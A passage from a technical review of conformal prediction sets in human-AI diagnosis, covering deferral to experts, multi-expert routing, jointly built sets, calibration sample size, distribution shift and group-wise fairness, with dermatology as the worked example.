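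Their argument is weaker for a restricted classifier whose answers are simply right or wrong. With only two outcomes, the number of patients helped minus the number harmed equals the change in correct answers, so the ranking always matches a ranking by accuracy. The problem returns once a clinic distinguishes harmless errors from dangerous ones, as it should. A harm limit can also mislead when the system changes over time. If each of five versions harms up to 1% of patients compared with the version before, the last may harm up to 5% compared with the physicians alone. The clinic should therefore keep comparing new versions with physicians' unaided diagnoses.

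### Whether to restrict physicians

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues point out that pilots already work with systems that restrict their choices in normal operation, and add that an expert should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances. The comparison is only partly convincing, because aircraft software blocks certain actions based on measurements of the aircraft and its surroundings, while a conformal set blocks a diagnosis because the model gave it a low score. At 90% coverage, the set blocks the correct diagnosis in about one case in ten.

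The off switch also means the dermatologist must again judge when to rely on the set, which the restriction was meant to make unnecessary. To use the switch well, the dermatologist would have to recognise the sets that lack the true diagnosis. Someone who could do that reliably would be better off with a free-choice system.

When the prediction set contains only one diagnosis, a physician who must choose from the set has no choice. An accurate model produces many such sets. A hospital that accepts this is automating those cases and should say so, since the physician's name on the record would suggest that somebody had checked them. The restriction also stops physicians from acting on information that the model doesn't have.

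The restriction is most dangerous under a distribution shift. In Zhang and colleagues' pool of photographs, coverage with glass blur was only 72%, so people who had to choose from those sets could not have been right more than 72% of the time, however well they recognised the objects.

Ferrario and colleagues write that "designers should not optimize for complementarity alone". They want evaluations to report the size of the gain, how stable it is over time and what is given up to achieve it, and they want patients and regulators to be able to assess the evidence. For a restricted system, what is given up would include the correct diagnoses that the restriction rules out.

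Requiring a physician to choose the final diagnosis from a set is not acceptable on the present evidence. The experiments used lay participants, noisy photographs of everyday things and a game. None tested experts who had good reason to reject a set. The requirement is easier to justify for routine work where errors do little harm and someone can reverse them. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues mention the annotation of clinical notes, in which medical experts match concepts in the text to labels from a very long list. As a compromise for diagnosis, a clinic could let physicians choose a diagnosis outside the set after recording a reason or asking a colleague. It could then check those cases against biopsy results to learn whether its physicians reject the set at the right times.

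*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that constrains the AI instead of the expert. The person first proposes a set of answers, the AI replies with its own set, and the two can continue for several rounds. The system limits how often the AI drops a true answer that the person had proposed, and the person remains free to decide. Users can define what counts as a violation, for example by counting a dropped true answer only if the person had proposed it in two consecutive rounds. In a simulated diagnosis task and a picture-reasoning study with real participants, the system kept violations at the chosen rate, and changing that rate shifted people's accuracy in predictable ways. However, the system adjusts its thresholds using the true answer after every case, and a dermatology clinic gets biopsy results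 for only some of its patients.

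## Leaving cases to the expert and building sets jointly

Some sets are more likely to mislead a dermatologist than to help. A system can defer these cases to the expert by showing no prediction. Babbar and colleagues found that conformal sets could be too large to be useful, so they proposed D-CP, a method that defers some cases and uses conformal prediction for the rest.

### Deferral before calibration

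D-CP builds on learning to defer, a family of methods that train a system to choose between making a prediction and handing the case to a human. It has four steps:

1. Train a deferral rule on labelled cases that the expert has also answered, so that the rule picks out cases the expert handles better than the model.
2. Apply the rule to the calibration sample and remove the cases it would defer.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from the remaining cases.
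4. Apply the rule to each new case. If it defers, the expert sees no prediction. Otherwise, the expert sees a set built with the new threshold and may still choose a label outside it.

Deferring cases to the expert shortens the remaining sets because cases that the model handles badly have high conformal scores. These scores raise the threshold, which lets more labels into every set, even for easy cases. The clinic's 19 calibration scores gave a threshold of 0.75 at α = 0.1, so a label needed a probability of at least 0.25 to be included. If the rule defers four of the 19 cases, with scores of 0.36, 0.66, 0.75 and 0.93, the threshold becomes the largest of the 15 remaining scores (16 × 0.9 = 14.4, rounded up to 15), which is 0.58. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.42, and the set for photograph B shrinks from "mole, melanoma" to "mole".

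Deferral does not always shrink the sets. If the rule removed the scores 0.42, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 instead, the average score would fall from 0.31 to 0.24, but the threshold would rise to 0.93 and the sets would grow. Babbar and colleagues' proof infers a lower quantile from a lower average score, which fails in cases like this one. A developer should therefore measure set sizes with and without deferral.

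On CIFAR-100, deferring 20% of cases reduced the average RAPS set size by 37%, from 3.75 labels to 2.36. The average can fall even if no set gets shorter, because the deferred cases tend to have long sets. If the deferred cases had averaged 9.3 labels and the rest had already averaged 2.36, removing the deferred cases would explain the whole reduction.

The coverage guarantee now applies only to the cases that the rule keeps:

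P(Y ∈ C(X) | the rule keeps the case) ≥ 1 − α

The conformal guarantee still holds for cases that get a set if the developers fix the deferral rule before calibration and apply it identically to calibration and new cases. Deferred cases have no set and no guarantee. With 20% deferral and 90% coverage, on average 72 of 100 patients get a set that contains the true diagnosis, 8 get a set that lacks it, and 20 depend on the dermatologist alone. If the dermatologist is right in 85% of the cases with sets and 60% of the deferred ones, joint accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. A clinic that reported only the 85% would leave out the deferred patients.

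Other systems decide what to withhold without considering the expert. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold on the model's confidence to determine which cases get a prediction, and another to determine the size of the sets. The developer specifies what share of cases the system must accept and how much error it may make on them. Within those limits, the method looks for the two thresholds that give the smallest average set. This is simpler than D-CP because it needs no record of the expert's answers, but a rule based only on the model's confidence can leave experts without help on the cases they also find hardest.

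### Testing deferral on 60 people

Babbar and colleagues compared D-CP with ordinary conformal sets in an experiment with 60 lay participants, who each classified 15 photographs. Accuracy was 76% with D-CP and 67% with ordinary sets, and participants also reported more trust with D-CP. The paper's text lists 30 people per group, but a figure caption lists 15.

The over-reliance figure of about 93% given earlier comes from this experiment and applies to ordinary sets that contained only wrong labels. If the deferral rule identifies such cases, it can prevent people from choosing those labels by showing them no set.

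The nine-point difference depends heavily on which 15 photographs Babbar and colleagues picked, and particularly on how many of the ordinary sets lacked the true label. At 90% coverage, one or two of 15 sets should lack it. They chose 12 photographs for which D-CP would show a set and three that it would defer, which matches a deferral rate of 20%, rather than drawing all 15 at random.

A nine-point gap on 15 photographs is about 1.35 correct answers per person. Three photographs with misleading sets would be enough to produce this gap if people were correct on about half of them without a set and 7% with one. D-CP could then have higher accuracy even if its shorter sets for the other 12 photographs made no difference. The gap could have been much smaller or larger with three easier or harder photographs in their place, however many people took part.

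The experiment also changed two things at once, since D-CP withheld some sets and shortened others. Researchers could separate the effects by adding a group that sees ordinary sets for the 12 photographs and no sets for the other three. If that group did as well as the D-CP group, recalibration would add little for the user.

An expert may also infer something from a missing prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians described in a later section, found that withholding inaccurate predictions reduced the harm they caused overall but increased false negatives.

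### Choosing among several experts

A clinic with several dermatologists also has to decide which of them gets a deferred case. Learning to defer usually ties the system to the experts it was trained with, so the clinic may have to retrain it when someone joins or leaves. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid this retraining by using the conformal set to choose the expert. If the set has one label, the system accepts it without consulting an expert. If it has several, the system sends the case to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart, and that expert's answer is final.

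They call this ability segregativity. The system computes it from the expert's past cases in which both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set, as the share that the expert got right. Suppose the set is "melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis". One dermatologist is right in 80% of all past cases but in only 12 of the 20 that involve these two labels. A colleague is right in 70% of all cases but in 18 of those 20, so the system chooses the colleague.

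The measure ignores answers outside the set. If the colleague also mistook many melanomas for moles, the measure would not count those errors, although the colleague could make the same mistake on the new case. Bary and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also assumes an expert is equally good at all images of one diagnosis.

The rule for empty sets depends on the score. With the simple score, the system sends the case to the expert with the highest overall accuracy. With randomized APS or RAPS, where an empty set usually signals high confidence, it uses the model's top prediction.

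Bary and colleagues tested the method in simulations, with three classifiers for each dataset. For CIFAR-10H, they used answers people had given earlier without seeing prediction sets. For HAM10000, a collection of 10,000 skin images in seven classes, they generated nine artificial experts with accuracies from 14% to 80%.

| Dataset | Model alone | Best expert | With deferral | Cases sent to experts |
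|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 91.4–93.2% | 99.0% | 99.2–99.5% | 49–64% |
| HAM10000 | 81.2–83.9% | 80.6% | 89.6–90.8% | 32–39% |

The gain on the skin images is large, but it was measured with artificial experts, and real dermatologists may have less distinct specialities. The strongest method that learns when to defer reached nearly the same accuracy on these images (89.2% to 90.2%) and sent only 7% to 15% of them to experts. Bary and colleagues attribute the difference in workload to that method's additional training of the classifier. Their own method needed 840 labels from each expert instead of 8,000, which would matter more to a small clinic. A clinic short of dermatologists' time might still prefer the method that sends them fewer images.

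In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen combine several experts' answers on the same case. All the experts first give an unrestricted answer, and the system drops anyone whose answer is outside the conformal set. For each label in the set, the system uses each remaining expert's confusion matrix to estimate how likely that expert would be to give their answer if the label were true. It keeps only probabilities above 50%, converts them to odds, and multiplies the odds. The label with the largest product becomes the provisional answer. The experts whose probability for that label was above 50% then choose again, from the set, and the majority decides.

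When the experts are competent, most of those who pass this test had already given the provisional answer. The method therefore works much like a vote weighted by each expert's reliability, and the last round usually confirms the result.

In simulations based on the CIFAR-10H answers, five experts selected in this way reached 98.1% to 98.5% accuracy, depending on the classifier. A single expert was right in 95.2% of cases, and the model alone in 92.7% to 96.3%. Another method for combining several experts with a model reached 97.2% to 97.9%. A logit model simulated the experts' final choices from the sets.

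The sets probably contributed only part of this gain. Paat and Shen set α at 0.1% or less, and the sets held roughly four to six of the ten labels, so they ruled out only about half. The calculation also treats the experts as independent, but several dermatologists may misread the same unusual melanoma. All five experts must look at every image before the selection begins, so the method adds work to improve accuracy, whereas deferral can save work.

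### A set that expert and model build together

The expert can also propose a set before the model does. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the expert's set, H(X), and use the model to remove some labels and add others. The resulting set, C(X), must meet two requirements:

loss of correct labels: P(Y ∉ C(X) | Y ∈ H(X)) ≤ ε

recovery of missed labels: P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y ∉ H(X)) ≥ 1 − δ

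The developer chooses ε and δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the system may remove the true label in at most 5% of the cases where the expert had included it, and must add it in at least 70% of the cases where the expert had left it out. Noorani and colleagues call removing the true label counterfactual harm and adding it complementarity. In earlier sections these terms referred to whether the final decision is right, but here they refer to the contents of a set.

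They prove that the smallest average set meeting both requirements comes from two cut-offs on the true probability p(y | x) of each label:

- keep a label that the expert proposed if 1 − p(y | x) ≤ b
- add a label that the expert did not propose if 1 − p(y | x) ≤ a

Every label makes the set one larger. A label that the expert proposed helps only with the limit on losses, and any other label helps only with recovery. In both groups, more probable labels help more, so the smallest set comes from adding each group's labels in order of probability until its requirement is met. This gives one cut-off for each group.

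Suppose b = 0.95 and a = 0.60, and the dermatologist proposes "melanoma, dermatofibroma" for photograph B. A proposed label needs a probability of at least 0.05, so melanoma (0.33) stays and dermatofibroma (0.03) is removed. Any other label needs at least 0.40, so mole (0.46) is added and basal cell carcinoma (0.12) is not. The final set is "mole, melanoma". If the dermatologist had proposed basal cell carcinoma, it would have stayed, because 0.12 is above 0.05.

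Building the set jointly lets the dermatologist's private knowledge affect it. A dermatologist who knows that the spot has changed in three months can propose melanoma, and the system will remove it only if the model assigns it a very low probability. The clinic also gets a record of the dermatologist's unaided opinion, which it needs to measure reliance.

In practice, the model's softmax scores replace the true probabilities, and the developers set the cut-offs by conformal calibration. They divide the calibration sample according to whether the expert's set contained the true label, and compute b from the cases where it did and a from the others. The coverage proof then applies to each group separately. Calibrating on two groups requires a larger sample than ordinary calibration. At ε = 0.02, the clinic needs at least 49 cases in which the dermatologist's set contained the true diagnosis,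 or b will be infinite and the system will never remove a label that the dermatologist proposed. A good dermatologist's sets also rarely miss the true diagnosis, which leaves few cases for computing a.

Overall coverage also depends on the expert. If the expert's sets contain the true label in 80% of cases, the requirements of 5% and 70% give coverage of at least 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

### Joint sets without live experts

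Noorani and colleagues tested the method on existing data rather than asking people to propose sets. For noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, they treated the most frequent answers from several earlier annotators as one expert's set. For diagnosis, they used artificial patient records and treated the top one or two diagnoses from a rule-based program as the expert's set. Each cell in the table gives coverage and the average number of labels.

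| Task | "Expert" alone | Joint sets | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, high noise | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.2%, 1.49 | 90.7%, 1.65 |
| Photographs, lower noise | 92.6%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.43 | 97.6%, 2.27 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

The joint sets had higher coverage than the expert's sets in every row of the results, and fewer labels than the model's own sets at similar coverage. The recovery targets ranged from 45% to 80%. (They are listed as δ, but the coverage figures match only if they are values of 1 − δ.) In another test, the method predicted a range for the crime rate in different communities. The "expert" ranges were centred on the true rate plus random noise, and the joint ranges again had better coverage and were narrower.

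The expert's contribution shrank as the model improved. The expert's input reduced the set size by about six labels with GPT-4o (2024), but by only 0.3 with GPT-5 (2025). (An appendix attributes the same GPT-5 joint results to GPT-5-mini.) With newer models, the expert's set would probably add even less, unless the expert knows something that the records omit.

These experiments also leave out the last step, in which someone chooses a label. Higher coverage and shorter sets both tend to help people choose correctly, but joint sets might have other effects. For example, a dermatologist whose suggestion is removed from the set might defend it or give it up too easily.

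### Cut-offs that adapt to people

Experts may change their proposals once they know how the system uses them. A dermatologist who notices that the model reliably adds common diagnoses might begin to list only rare ones. The new cases would no longer resemble the calibration sample, and the guarantees would fail.

Noorani and colleagues therefore describe an online version, which adjusts the cut-offs after every case. If the dermatologist listed the true diagnosis and the final set lost it, the cut-off b rises by η(1 − ε), where η is a step size. If the final set kept it, b falls by ηε. With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, b rises by 0.0475 after a loss and falls by 0.0025 after a success. These changes cancel out at one loss for every 19 successes, a loss rate of 5%. The other cut-off changes in the same way after cases in which the dermatologist missed the true diagnosis.

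The guarantee needs no assumption about the patients or the dermatologist, but it holds only over long periods. With these settings, the loss rate is within 21 percentage points of the target after 100 cases in which the dermatologist had the true diagnosis, and within 2.1 points after 1,000. In simulations, the adaptive version stayed close to its targets when the photographs became less noisy, when the "experts" began to list three labels instead of two, and when the patients became older. The version with fixed cut-offs drifted away from the targets.

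### Several rounds of revision

In 2026, Noorani and colleagues published a multi-round system that applies the same idea to a conversation, in which the person and the AI exchange messages as well as sets. The cut-offs stay fixed during each conversation. In the tests, the researchers counted a loss if the AI's set ever left out the true answer when it was in the person's latest set. They counted a failure of recovery if the true answer was missing from both sets in the last round.

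The multi-round limit also applies to losses averaged over all problems, while the single-round limit covers only problems in which the expert had the true label. If the expert has the true label in 70% of problems, a multi-round limit of 5% permits losses in about 7% of those problems.

In a simulation of diagnosis with two language models, GPT-4o-mini played a physician who knew the patient's age, sex and first symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played an assistant with other clinical evidence. When the limit on losses was looser, the simulated physician abandoned correct diagnoses more often. This is weak evidence about real physicians, because GPT-4o-mini was told not to repeat its previous answer stubbornly, and its instructions stressed that the assistant had evidence the physician could not see.

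The experiment with people had 50 participants from Prolific, who each estimated the number of shapes in 20 pictures. They saw a picture for one second and gave a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant, which had a much noisier copy of the picture, replied with its own set. Participants then looked again for half a second, revised their range, saw another set from the AI and gave a final range. Noorani and colleagues randomly assigned them to three versions of the system:

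| Version | Target for losses | Target for failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

In version A, participants who started with the right number in their range dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the AI kept it, and in 35.3% when the AI dropped it. In version B, participants who started without the right number found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's set included it, and in 6.4% when it did not.

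These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the AI's sets. Pictures on which the AI left out the right number may also have been harder for people, who would then have changed their minds more often anyway. The 35.3% figure also rests on few trials. Version A had about 330 trials and a target of 5%, which allows about 17 losses, and 6 out of 17 is 35.3%.

The comparison between versions is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. Participants abandoned correct ranges more often with version B than with version A, and recovered from wrong ones more often with A than with C. The limits on the AI's sets appear to affect what people decide, although only 16 or 17 people used each version. No group worked alone or saw ordinary conformal sets, so we can't tell from this experiment whether this control makes people more accurate than a simpler display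 would.

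## Coverage for small samples, single cases and subgroups

The coverage rate shown beside a conformal set is an average over all patients and all the calibration samples a clinic might have drawn. The rate for a particular patient, or for the calibration sample the clinic actually used, can be quite different.

### An average over unequal groups

Suppose that a fifth of a clinic's patients have dark skin, and that the developers trained the model mostly on photographs of light skin. These invented figures would still satisfy a 90% guarantee:

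| Patients | Share of cases | Coverage | Covered cases per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 80% | 98% | 78.4 |
| Dark skin | 20% | 58% | 11.6 |
| **All** | **100%** | **90%** | **90.0** |

For patients with dark skin, the sets omit the true diagnosis in 42 of 100 cases, compared with 2 of 100 for everyone else. A dermatologist who reads "90%" beside such a patient's set is relying on a rate that doesn't hold for that group. Coverage can be even lower for smaller groups without changing the average much. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's fall in blood pressure, with 95% coverage. The range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients was high enough to keep the overall rate at 95%.

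Nor is 58% the probability for an individual patient. The same patient may also be over 70 and have a blurred photograph, and each of those groups has its own coverage. Ideally, the guarantee would hold for the exact case, which is the strictest form of conditional coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every possible case x

If a photograph fully determines the diagnosis, a finished prediction set either contains it or doesn't, so the probability of coverage for that photograph is 0 or 1. In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) also find conditional coverage harder to interpret for such images. In practice, a clinic can only measure coverage for groups of patients.

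### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee conditional coverage only by giving uninformative answers. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that the predicted ranges must be infinitely long on average. A textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues addresses labels of any kind.

No two skin photographs are identical, so the calibration sample contains none that matches the new one exactly. Unless we assume that similar photographs have similar diagnoses, any of the five diagnoses could be the true one, and the guarantee has to hold whichever it is. The set must therefore include each diagnosis at least 90% of the time, so it contains at least 4.5 labels on average. A computer could do as well without looking at the photograph, by showing all five labels 90% of the time and an empty set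 otherwise.

Barber and colleagues also considered the weaker goal of guaranteeing coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients. A simple way to achieve this is to lower the error rate from α to α × δ. To guarantee 90% coverage for every group that includes at least a fifth of patients, the clinic would aim for 98% overall. The sets would then miss 2 diagnoses per 100 patients, and even if both were in the same group of 20, that group would have 90% coverage.

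Lowering the error rate to protect every possible group of a given size makes the prediction sets much larger. Barber and colleagues proved that no method offering this protection can do essentially better. A useful guarantee is possible for a limited collection of groups, such as patients who resemble each other by some chosen measure, but more complex collections require larger sets.

Jessica Hullman uses this impossibility result to criticize medical papers that promise individualized uncertainty. She grants that relaxed forms of conditional coverage exist, but none of them makes the uncertainty truly personal. In reply to a reader, she adds that people seem to confuse using a patient's data to build the set with guaranteeing coverage for that patient.

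The claim still appears in print, for example in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, December 2025), which applies conformal prediction to images of skin lesions. The paper correctly describes the guarantee as marginal but adds that the method "provides a confidence bound for each patient". Each patient does get a set whose size reflects the model's uncertainty, which can be useful, but the method doesn't give an error rate for that patient. The plan to compare sets across sex, age and ethnicity is sounder, because anyone with enough labelled cases can count how often each group's sets contain the true label.

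### The luck of the calibration sample

Even the average coverage over all patients depends on which cases are in the calibration sample. With 19 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest conformal score. One clinic's threshold might be higher than the true-label scores of 97% of its future patients, and another's higher than those of only 80%. These percentages would be the two clinics' coverage, although both followed the same procedure correctly.

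If the cases are independent draws and no scores tie, realized coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

realized coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, the mean is exactly 1 − α and the standard deviation is √(α(1−α)/(n+2)). For α = 0.1, this gives:

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
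|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 499 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |
| 999 | 0.95 points | almost zero |

With 19 calibration cases, coverage falls between about 77% and 98% in nine samples out of ten. With 1,000, it falls between 88% and 92% in about 96% of samples, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes.

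A clinic has to measure realized coverage on labelled cases outside the calibration sample. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that a finite test sample adds its own randomness. If true coverage were 90%, the coverage measured on 100 test patients would still have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications*, argue that this variation undermines a common selling point of the method, that its guarantee holds for calibration samples of any size. The guarantee holds on average over many calibration samples, but a clinic normally calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for many patients. If that threshold happens to give low coverage, coverage will stay low until the clinic recalibrates.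 The clinic therefore needs to know what coverage to expect given its own calibration sample.

To demonstrate the problem, Kladny and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in images from the colon, and calibrated it repeatedly with samples of 10, 50 and 200 images. Average coverage was above 90% for every sample size. With 10 images, however, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, which agrees with the 20% that the Beta distribution predicts. With 200 images, such failures disappeared from their results. (The formula puts them at between 1% and 2%.)

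They recommend large calibration samples, though they don't name a minimum size, and guarantees that account for sample size. They also want reporting standards that make clear to clinicians and regulators what a deployed system can be expected to do, and new methods that give meaningful guarantees when data are scarce.

They are right about what the theorem means for a single clinic. A manufacturer that supplied hundreds of clinics, each with its own small sample, could expect coverage to average 90% across them, but that average wouldn't help patients at a clinic whose sample happened to produce low coverage. But they go too far in saying that guarantees for a single calibration are useful only with very large samples. By the formula they cite, 200 cases give about a 98% chance that coverage is at least 85%. A hospital may easily find 200 cases of a common condition, but it may need many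 years to find that many cases of a rare disease.

A clinic can also guard against an unlucky calibration sample by setting a higher coverage target. With 999 calibration cases, a target of about 91.5% gives a 95% chance that realized coverage is at least 90%, and should make the sets only slightly larger. With 19 cases, no finite threshold gives this assurance, because even using the largest of the 19 scores would leave coverage below 90% in 13.5% of samples. The clinic would need at least 29 cases.

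### Images from other hospitals

Even a large calibration sample doesn't ensure coverage if the new images differ from the ones in it. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested this on tissue slides from five clinics. They trained tumour-detection networks on slides from three of them, calibrated APS sets on 1,000 images, and averaged the results over five networks with ten calibration samples each. Coverage met the target on new images from the same three clinics but fell below it on images from the other two.

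Coverage met the target again after recalibration on 1,000 images from the new clinics. A hospital can restore the guarantee without retraining the model, but it needs its own labelled images and has to know that a shift has occurred. The networks were ResNet-34s, a design from the mid-2010s, and newer ones may lose less coverage. They are unlikely to avoid the problem entirely, because the newer model that Sharifdeen and colleagues tested on eye photographs also became badly calibrated on images from other sources.

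Coverage can also fail when the images look the same but the mix of diagnoses changes. When Mehrtens and colleagues changed the proportions of the two classes by resampling images from the original clinics, coverage again missed its target. The likely reason is that coverage differs between classes. In a second dataset of seven skin conditions, with 500 images used for calibration, they found that coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma.

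For example, if moles make up 70% of a general clinic's cases and have 95% coverage, while other conditions have 78%, overall coverage is about 90%. If a specialist clinic uses the same system and only 40% of its cases are moles, coverage falls to about 85%, even though the model handles each condition the same way. Mehrtens and colleagues advise clinics that know their own mix of diagnoses, for instance from past patient records, to resample or weight the calibration sample to match it.

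A clinic would want high coverage of melanoma, but low coverage is easy to overlook. A dermatologist who checked the system against a few hundred biopsy results would find about 90% coverage overall and might not check melanoma separately.

Coverage also varied with set size. On the skin images, singletons had coverage above the target, so larger sets must have fallen below it on average. Mehrtens and colleagues criticise the practice in earlier papers of accepting only singletons to raise accuracy, because the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to sets of any particular size. They recommend selective classification instead, in which the system answers only when its top score passes a cut-off calibrated to guarantee the accuracy of the accepted answers.

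They conclude in the abstract that conformal predictions "are not reliable for subsets of the data", the kind of blanket statement Hullman criticises. They are fairer in the body of the paper, where they mention methods that calibrate separately for each class or group of patients, but object that these methods need more labelled data than many clinics have.

### Unequal gains from the same sets

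If sets have low coverage for one group of patients, one possible remedy is to equalize coverage between groups. In their second trial, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether this makes decisions fairer. They used group-wise calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, which computes a separate threshold from each group's own calibration cases so that the coverage guarantee holds within each group. For each of the three tasks, they randomly assigned 200 lay participants to four conditions of 50 people each: no help, ordinary conformal sets, average-k sets, and sets with group-wise calibration.

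The groups were based on apparent age for photographs and on gender for biographies and speech. Participants did 20 practice cases and then 50 test cases. They chose from 20 occupations for photographs, 10 occupations for biographies or 8 emotions for speech, and could pick a label outside the prediction set. They saw each photograph for one second. After each case, participants learned the correct answer, and they earned a small bonus for each one they got right. Cresswell and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis, which accounted for repeated answers by the same person and for the difficulty of each case.

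The table gives the odds of a correct answer with each kind of set, divided by the odds without help. A value below 1 means people did worse with sets than without them.

| Task and group | Ordinary sets | Group-wise sets | Average-k sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, middle-aged | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Photographs, older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Photographs, age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
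| Biographies, women | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Speech, women | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Speech, men | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

If participants without help were right on 60% of the photographs in each age group, their accuracy with group-wise sets would be about 67% for photographs of younger people and 58% for those of older people. With ordinary sets, accuracy would rise for both groups, to 67% and 62%.

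Cresswell and colleagues summarise the inequality by dividing the largest odds ratio in a task by the smallest. The next table lists this ratio with the largest differences between groups in coverage and in average set size.

| Task | Sets | Coverage gap | Set-size gap | Largest odds ratio / smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Group-wise | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
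| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Group-wise | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Speech | Group-wise | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

Group-wise calibration nearly removed the coverage gaps, but the benefits became more unequal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set length. When a model is less accurate for one group, ordinary sets tend to cover that group too rarely and the other too often. Equalizing coverage therefore requires adding labels to the harder group's sets and removing labels from the easier group's sets. People choose better from short sets, and best from singletons, so the group that the model already handled well gains the most.

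In the photograph task, the model was most accurate for younger people, by up to 22 points. Participants without help also found the photographs of younger people easier. The sets therefore had extra labels in cases where people were already struggling, and more often contained only one label in cases where they needed less help. Differences in how often participants chose from the sets did not explain the unequal gains.

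The ratio in the last column is weak evidence for this conclusion. It can't fall below 1, so chance differences between groups can only raise it. Cresswell and colleagues don't test whether the ratios for ordinary and group-wise sets differ significantly. Older people appeared in only about three of the 50 photographs each participant saw, so the 0.91 is imprecise, and the true value could easily be 1. If the two methods were equally fair, group-wise sets would come out worse in all three tasks one time in eight by chance.

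The results for the group that gained least provide a better argument. When group-wise sets replaced ordinary ones, its odds ratio fell from 1.06 to 0.91 for photographs, from 1.46 to 1.44 for biographies and from 1.34 to 1.12 for speech. Equal coverage was meant to protect such groups, but it showed no sign of doing so in the trial.

### Equal set size as an alternative

Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes, or equal shares of single-label sets, across groups, because both were more closely related to fair outcomes than coverage was. No participants saw sets built to be equal in size, so this advice rests on a correlation across nine combinations of task and method. In the biography task, the average-k sets differed in size between women and men by only 0.01 labels, while the group-wise sets differed by 0.43. The two methods still had almost the same odds ratios,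 so set size can't fully explain how fair the outcomes were.

The follow-up, *Beyond Procedure*, tested more methods by using language models from 2024 and 2025 in place of people. The models were given the same kinds of cases and sets, plus a fourth task, predicting income brackets, with race as the group. In the three original tasks, group-wise sets were again less fair than ordinary ones, but the size of the effect often differed from the human results. For speech, the largest relative difference in benefit between groups under group-wise calibration was 28% with people and 79% with the model. The models are therefore useful for choosing which methods to test on people, but unreliable for estimating how large an effect will be.

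Across all methods, results in each of the four tasks were fairer when the gap in set size between groups was smaller, but less fair when the coverage gap was smaller. Label-clustered conformal prediction best combined fairness with accuracy. It sorts the labels into a few clusters of similar difficulty and computes one threshold for each, without using information about which group a person belongs to. The prediction set includes every label whose score is within its cluster's threshold. For biographies and speech, using two clusters gave the smallest difference in set size between women and men.

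If the model is worse at recognising melanoma on dark skin, sets of equal size will omit melanoma more often for those patients. Lay participants guessing occupations could often name the right one even when the set omitted it, but a dermatologist might not think of a missing diagnosis. A developer could also equalise set sizes by adding wrong labels to the easier group's sets, which would make the results look fairer without helping either group.

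### The price of each remedy

A larger calibration sample makes realized coverage more predictable without lengthening the sets, and it allows separate thresholds for smaller groups. Differences between groups remain as long as everyone shares one threshold. The clinic could instead use the labels to train a better classifier, which might shorten the sets for everybody.

Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer cases for each threshold. If a clinic has 999 cases and a group makes up 2% of them, the group's threshold is calculated from about 20 cases, and its coverage again has a standard deviation of more than 6 percentage points. Dividing the 999 cases by six skin types, two sexes and seven diagnoses would make 84 groups with an average of about 12 cases each. At α = 0.1, every prediction set for a group with fewer than nine cases would contain every label.

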